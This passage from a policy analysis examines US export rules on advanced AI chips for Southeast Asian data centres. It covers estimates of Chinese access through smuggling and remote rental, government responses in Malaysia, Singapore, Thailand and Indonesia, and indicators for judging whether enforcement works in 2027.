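The requirement greatly reduces what investigators have to prove. If the Californian company had made the same sale in December 2026 without a licence, BIS could prove a violation just by showing that the servers went to Malaysia and that the exemption didn't apply. It wouldn't need to find the Shenzhen company, though the hidden owner would still matter for the size of the penalty and for any criminal case.

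Under wider licence rules, ordinary buyers now have to wait for a decision even if no one suspects them of anything. BIS can also refuse a licence on suspicion alone, so a Malaysian company with a shareholder who looks suspicious but is innocent may lose its chips without a chance to see the evidence.

Under the exemption, an American cloud company can get chips for its data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian operator there has to apply for one. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) suggests that this could give American cloud companies an advantage in Thailand. The justification is presumably that US authorities can get an American company's records more easily, and can punish it if it lies.

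Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". The "or" could matter, because a Malaysian operator might argue that it needs no licence if it is buying the servers for an American tenant. If that argument succeeds, an investigator should check whether the tenant actually used the servers and for how long, because handing them to a different company afterwards could be an in-country transfer that needs its own licence.

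A Californian company with a Chinese parent also seems to qualify for the exemption, because its headquarters are in the United States. The exemption would help it little, since the older headquarters test would still require a licence for chips it received in Malaysia. But if the Chinese parent were hidden, applying either the exemption or the headquarters test properly would depend on somebody finding that parent.

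An American company that uses the exemption to get its chips in Johor without a licence still needs one under the remote access rule before it supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers.

### Threats against governments, and their replies

BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It might consider consequences such as restricting their exports to the United States or lowering their status in the US export control system, which could mean more licence requirements for other goods too. It might also put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List or temporarily ban exports to them. The rule's summary doesn't explain what counts as tolerating evasion. A government could fail to stop evasion because it doesn't want to, has no law against it, or doesn't know about it.

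President Trump went further in public on 20 November, saying "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promising "tremendous penalties" for companies that build them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). He gave no details and said he hadn't briefed his officials. The rule contains no such ban, so companies should follow it for now. EconoTimes also notes that China called the controls "economic coercion".

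Tham (2026), in *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government could facilitate US checks on companies there. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, but it will act against businesses that use the country to get around them or that break its own laws. On 17 November its digital minister met Kessler, the head of BIS, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for access to US technology.

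Wong also said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but only 1% of the chips in use, according to figures Tham cites. Many companies place their orders through a Singapore office, so an investigator shouldn't treat the gap as evidence of smuggling. This practice also limits the effect of the new requirement, because a licence depends mainly on where the chips are going and who will get them, not on where the buyer receives the invoice.

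Thailand's reaction was fairly calm. The commerce ministry stressed that the US measure is a case-by-case licence requirement rather than a ban, and that only 0.7% of Thailand's chip imports come from the United States, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). That figure offers only limited reassurance, because it covers chips of every kind and the US rules also apply to advanced chips made in Taiwan. The ministry was worried about investment in data centres, however, and wanted to discuss the criteria and exemptions with Washington. The finance ministry expected chips to take somewhat longer to arrive but thought the rule might help bring order to the industry, according to Posttoday (2026), another Thai news site.

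Indonesia's digital minister announced on 27 November that the government had prepared three measures in response to US export controls on AI chips (Antara News, *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls*, 2026). Four days later, the United States said it was ready to set up secure AI export cooperation with Indonesia (Antara News, *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia*, 2026). An agreement could help inspectors a great deal if it gave them a right to visit data centres.

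Malaysia has the most to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the US rules and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of them. He also wanted the United States to clarify how the rules apply to data centres that provide services to third parties, the most important question for rental. He said Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports and would need shipping manifests before it could act.

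According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but not similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere. The November rule instead covers advanced chips that arrive in Malaysia for use in data centres. Anwar may have been describing a separate trade negotiation, or he may have misunderstood the rule. Either way, investigators can't tell from his answer whether Malaysia would help find out who is renting chips in Johor.

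According to The News International, Johari told parliament the same day that Malaysia can't enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" and that he had asked the United States for a list. Reporters and researchers have found importers such as Speedmatrix in Malaysian customs data, but customs records may not separate AI servers from ordinary ones, and the importer may not be the company that ends up with the chips.

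The United States can supply part of such a list from its new licence applications and exemption reports, but for earlier sales it would have to ask Nvidia and the server makers. The Act generally keeps licensing information confidential, though the Commerce Department can release it if it decides this is in the national interest. If Washington refuses to share the names, it will have a harder time arguing that Malaysia tolerates evasion.

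## Measuring whether enforcement reduces access

BIS can count arrests, fines and listings, but these don't show how much computing power Chinese companies have. If agents seize 5,000 chips, the buyer may do without them or find another 5,000 elsewhere. To measure what enforcement achieves, researchers have to estimate how much computing power Chinese companies get through each route, and how much of it they could replace if that route closed.

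Most researchers count chips in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's. An H200 counts as 1, a B200 as 2.3 to 2.5 depending on the source, and an H20 (a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China) as about 0.15. The remote access threshold is about 758 H100e. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) uses nearly the same rate, equating 790 million TPP (total processing performance) with 50,000 H100s. The unit ignores memory, so it understates how well chips such as the H20 run trained models.

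### Smuggling

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated how many AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers there by the number of chips each sold. Their median estimate was about 140,000 chips, and CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) describes these data as "patchy and likely unreliable".

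*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates the total smuggled by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second, with a median of 700,000, follows the CNAS method of counting sellers.

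The first estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. The 25% is little more than an informed guess, since it comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If 150,000 H100e of the detected chips really reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and less than 190,000 at 80%.

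Two unproven cases account for most of the alleged chips in Epoch AI's database. Of about 282,000 H100 equivalents, 141,000 come from the Super Micro case and 111,000 from the Megaspeed case. The Megaspeed figure is based on a press report that the company imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. It also treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since linked Megaspeed to a defendant in the Super Micro case, so some chips may be counted twice.

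Customs records offer a partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because a smuggler has to deceive officials in Malaysia but can often declare the goods honestly in China, where selling these chips is legal. At the prices in the two big cases, roughly $15,000 to $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would pay for about 180,000 to 210,000 H100e. But trade statistics often disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of the servers may have contained no controlled chips.

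### Rental and overseas subsidiaries

The best estimate for rental, from ChinaTalk's spring 2026 article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is a median of 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk listed known projects, gave each a range of possible sizes and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty among the known projects is the size of a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. The multiplier is also uncertain, because no one knows how many smaller cloud companies have Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say.

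King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. To get the upper bound, King started with about 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million. Removing the computing that leading US labs use left 11 million, and further adjustments brought it to 9 million. This is everything Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and they don't rent all of it. The lower bound comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it.

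Neither source gives a separate figure for overseas subsidiaries. ChinaTalk's total includes both clusters that Chinese companies built abroad and chips they rented from others, so adding a subsidiary figure to it would count some chips twice. Separating the two would require tracing ownership, which BIS often hasn't finished doing. Megaspeed's purchases come to roughly 240,000 H100e. If BIS proved that Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, they would all count as subsidiary purchases, except for any chips that went to China.

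| Source of computing power | Median, H100e | Range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | ChinaTalk |
| Rental and Chinese-built clusters abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| Rental | Probably near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million | King |
| Overseas subsidiaries alone | No estimate | | |
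| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | ChinaTalk |

ChinaTalk's four medians add up to about 2.8 million H100e. A second ChinaTalk author estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got 2.8 million. The two didn't compare figures until they had finished. The match is encouraging, but the second author says that estimating from companies' needs involved more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

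Rental is probably the largest of the three restricted routes, although the ranges overlap. The delay in sending data between China and the data centre seems unlikely to keep Chinese companies from using much of it for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts they can for that reason. In training, the chips mainly need fast connections to each other, and an engineer in Hangzhou can wait a fraction of a second for a response. Alibaba and ByteDance were already training models in Southeast Asia by November 2025, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

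### What companies do when a route closes

In April 2025 the US government stopped sales of the H20 to China. By July smugglers had brought in over $1 billion of better chips, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Before the ban, Chinese companies had legally bought almost $18 billion of H20s over roughly 15 months. Those chips amounted to about 220,000 H100e, or 44,000 every three months. In processing speed, smuggling during the ban therefore roughly matched the sales that the ban stopped.

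The smuggled chips were worth much less than the H20 sales they replaced, which had been about $3.6 billion over three months, and some of the smuggling would have happened without the ban. But Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. Fudzilla's *Chinese firms get their Nvidia fix in Southeast Asia* (2025) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that training abroad rose steadily after the ban. Blackwell chips were becoming available at the same time, so companies might have gone abroad for those anyway.

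If Chinese companies lose access to large rentals, they have several ways to replace some of the computing power.

The 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November would replace more than half of the rented computing power in ChinaTalk's estimate. King reports that H200 licences are capped at 75,000 chips per customer, so a Chinese company could get permission to import about 99 times as much computing power as it can rent from one foreign data centre without a licence. US conditions have slowed licensed sales, and Beijing has been reluctant to allow them, according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

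This form of replacement can also reduce the supply of chips to US customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for other customers, because both use the same scarce memory. On that basis, for each H200 sent to China, US customers lose 1.7 times the processing power China gains. The calculation assumes that manufacturers can't make any more of the memory, so it is close to a worst case.

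*Chinese-made chips.* Huawei made about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100 equivalents in ChinaTalk's domestic total. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years, because China has trouble making enough chips and the software for them is unreliable. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about supply. It conservatively estimates that SMIC's advanced production will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. But Huawei's AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which China has struggled to make in quantity. Chinese chips can probably replace some rentals in 2027, mostly for running models.

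A company that wanted to rent 20,000 H100e in pieces below the threshold would need 27 unconnected operators. Chinese companies would need more than 1,350 separate services to replace all the rented computing in ChinaTalk's estimate this way. Small rentals are also poor for training, which needs many chips constantly exchanging data. They work much better for running finished models, because answering a user's question takes only a few chips at a time. Moonshot's enquiries in Europe were mainly about running models, according to Tom's Hardware, so small rentals would suit them.

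Moving a large contract to another foreign country helps Chinese companies less, because the remote access rule applies there too. The rule doesn't seem to apply inside the United States, so they could respond by renting more there, though US authorities could at least subpoena the customer records.

Companies can also get by with less computing power. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, which found that Chinese organisations were training their models on the output of American ones, partly to make up for the chip controls. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of the results of expensive training without paying for all of it.

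### How much could a complete cut-off slow Moonshot?

Moonshot normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects the gap between releases to grow to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If computing power limits its pace, a doubled gap is roughly what you'd expect from a company that gets half its computing power abroad and can't replace it.

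This is the most direct evidence that remote access matters to a leading Chinese lab, but it is only a forecast. The remote access rule doesn't cut Moonshot off entirely, because data centres can apply for licences and small rentals don't need one. Someone at Moonshot might also exaggerate the harm to try to get the rule softened.

The same article describes a more complicated case at Z.AI, another Chinese developer, which planned to release a model with about 3 trillion parameters in November and missed the date. One source partly blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation, and thought the new rule could delay the model further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a model a quarter of the size, and says that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Z.AI's release dates alone wouldn't be enough to tell how much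 of any delay came from the rule.

Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several Chinese AI companies, concludes that shortages of computing power were holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI had about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Losing rented chips will hurt a company that is already short of computing power more than one with plenty to spare.

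### Is closing remote access a good idea?

Some opponents of the rule argue that rental is the best arrangement the United States could hope for, because Chinese companies stay dependent on American technology and a data centre can cut them off within hours, whereas nobody can switch off a smuggled chip in China. The arrangements are also fairly open, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes them as "not clandestine or illicit" under the law before November. If customers turn to smugglers instead, BIS will know less about the chips they have.

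The part about dependence seems right to me only to the extent that the threat of a cut-off is believable, and long contracts make it less believable. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

 

The ease of monitoring rented chips also helps only if someone monitors them. The US government had no general way to find out who was renting, and at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology through foreign cloud services, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The rule could preserve some of rental's advantages if BIS grants licences on condition that operators report what their Chinese customers use. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the opponents' argument becomes much stronger.

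Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long warned that export controls help Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as the controls tightened, and that developers are adapting more models to them. In the short run, though, Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make. Beijing's reluctance over the H200 also suggests that it would support domestic chipmakers whatever Washington did. The long-run effect is harder to judge. Engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia, so a rule that slows Chinese labs in 2027 could leave the United States with less influence over them in 2032.

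Data centre operators that follow the rules bear much of the cost of enforcement, because they still have to pay their lenders if a building is finished but has no chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported on 1 December that Nvidia had told local partners it was temporarily suspending shipments. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gave no country-by-country evidence for its choice of five countries and didn't say how it would measure success.

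Operators that already have chips may lose less, because they can look for other customers. Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange Liquid Compute, says that Asian data centres are trying to sell their spare capacity to American buyers. The hourly price of a B300 on the company's index fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026). For an operator with 1,000 B300s in constant use, that drop would reduce annual revenue of $68 million by about $4.6 million, while failing to find a new customer would eliminate all of it.

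BIS also had only 25 enforcement officials overseas in July. Licensing shifts some of the work to sellers and operators, who have to show who their customers are, and The Business Times reports that banks have begun asking data centres for the same information. Because computing power is concentrated in large clusters, BIS can start with the biggest. Somebody still has to check the answers, because dishonest operators will send in false customer lists if BIS only collects them.

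### Signs of success or failure in 2027

| Indicator | Starting point | Sign that access is falling | Sign that it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-market price of a B300 server in China | $2.8 million in early November 2026 | The price rises or stays high while legal prices fall | The price drops towards the legal one without many new licensed imports |
| B300 rental price outside China | $7.19 an hour on 24 November 2026 | Prices fall further in Asia than in the United States | Asian operators fill their capacity through new, unexplained resellers |
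| Licences for existing rentals | Operators need them by 17 February 2027 | Large operators apply or end the service | Few apply, and their Chinese customers stay |
| Size of new contracts | No public figures | Few contracts sit just below 758 H100e | Many do, especially with related customers |
| Server trade between Malaysia and China | A $3.2 billion gap in 2024 and 2025 | The gap narrows and no similar gap opens elsewhere | The gap grows, or moves to Thailand or Vietnam |

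The two prices are more useful together, because if the rule works, computing power should become cheaper outside China, where operators have lost customers, and more expensive inside it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives the black-market price as $2.8 million per "rack". This probably means an eight-chip server, because a full 72-chip rack costs more than that even on the legal market. If so, the black-market price was already about 5.5 times the legal one before the rule took effect, since Datasection agreed in May to pay about $512,000 per B300 server.

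The fall in rental prices isn't yet good evidence that the rule reduced access. Jain says prices had already started falling in October and were still 58% higher in late November than a year earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a wider surplus of Nvidia servers. Downing says Nvidia had already required its cloud partners to keep 51% of their business non-Chinese before the rule. Prices are also harder to interpret because Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity in early November. The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported the rush, though Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) notes that the story relied on three unnamed people.

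Licence applications should provide earlier evidence. Tencent's reported service in Osaka has about 11,400 H100e of computing power, and ChinaTalk's rental estimate would equal about 90 services of that size. The real number of services is probably lower, because a few clusters are much bigger and some of the chips may be in the United States. Even so, if BIS has received only five applications by March and few operators have ended their Chinese contracts, many operators are probably ignoring the rule. BIS could publish the number of applications without naming anyone.

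Company accounts can also help. If Datasection has no licence but still receives income from NauNau Japan, Tencent's reported intermediary, after February, BIS would have reason to ask whether Tencent is still using the chips. If that income disappears and a new reseller starts paying Datasection a similar amount, BIS would have reason to ask whether the reseller is acting for Tencent.

Model releases will take longer to interpret. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, so on its usual schedule it would release another major model in January 2027. That release wouldn't be evidence against the rule, because Moonshot could have trained the model before the grace period for existing services ends on 17 February. The release after that is a better test, though improved defences against distillation could also delay it.

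All these figures should be compared with growth elsewhere. The computing power of new AI chips sold worldwide is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese rentals grew at that rate from ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, they would reach about 2.6 million by the end of 2026. A count of 1.5 million by then would be an increase of nearly half, but Chinese companies would be renting a smaller share of the world's computing power than a year earlier.
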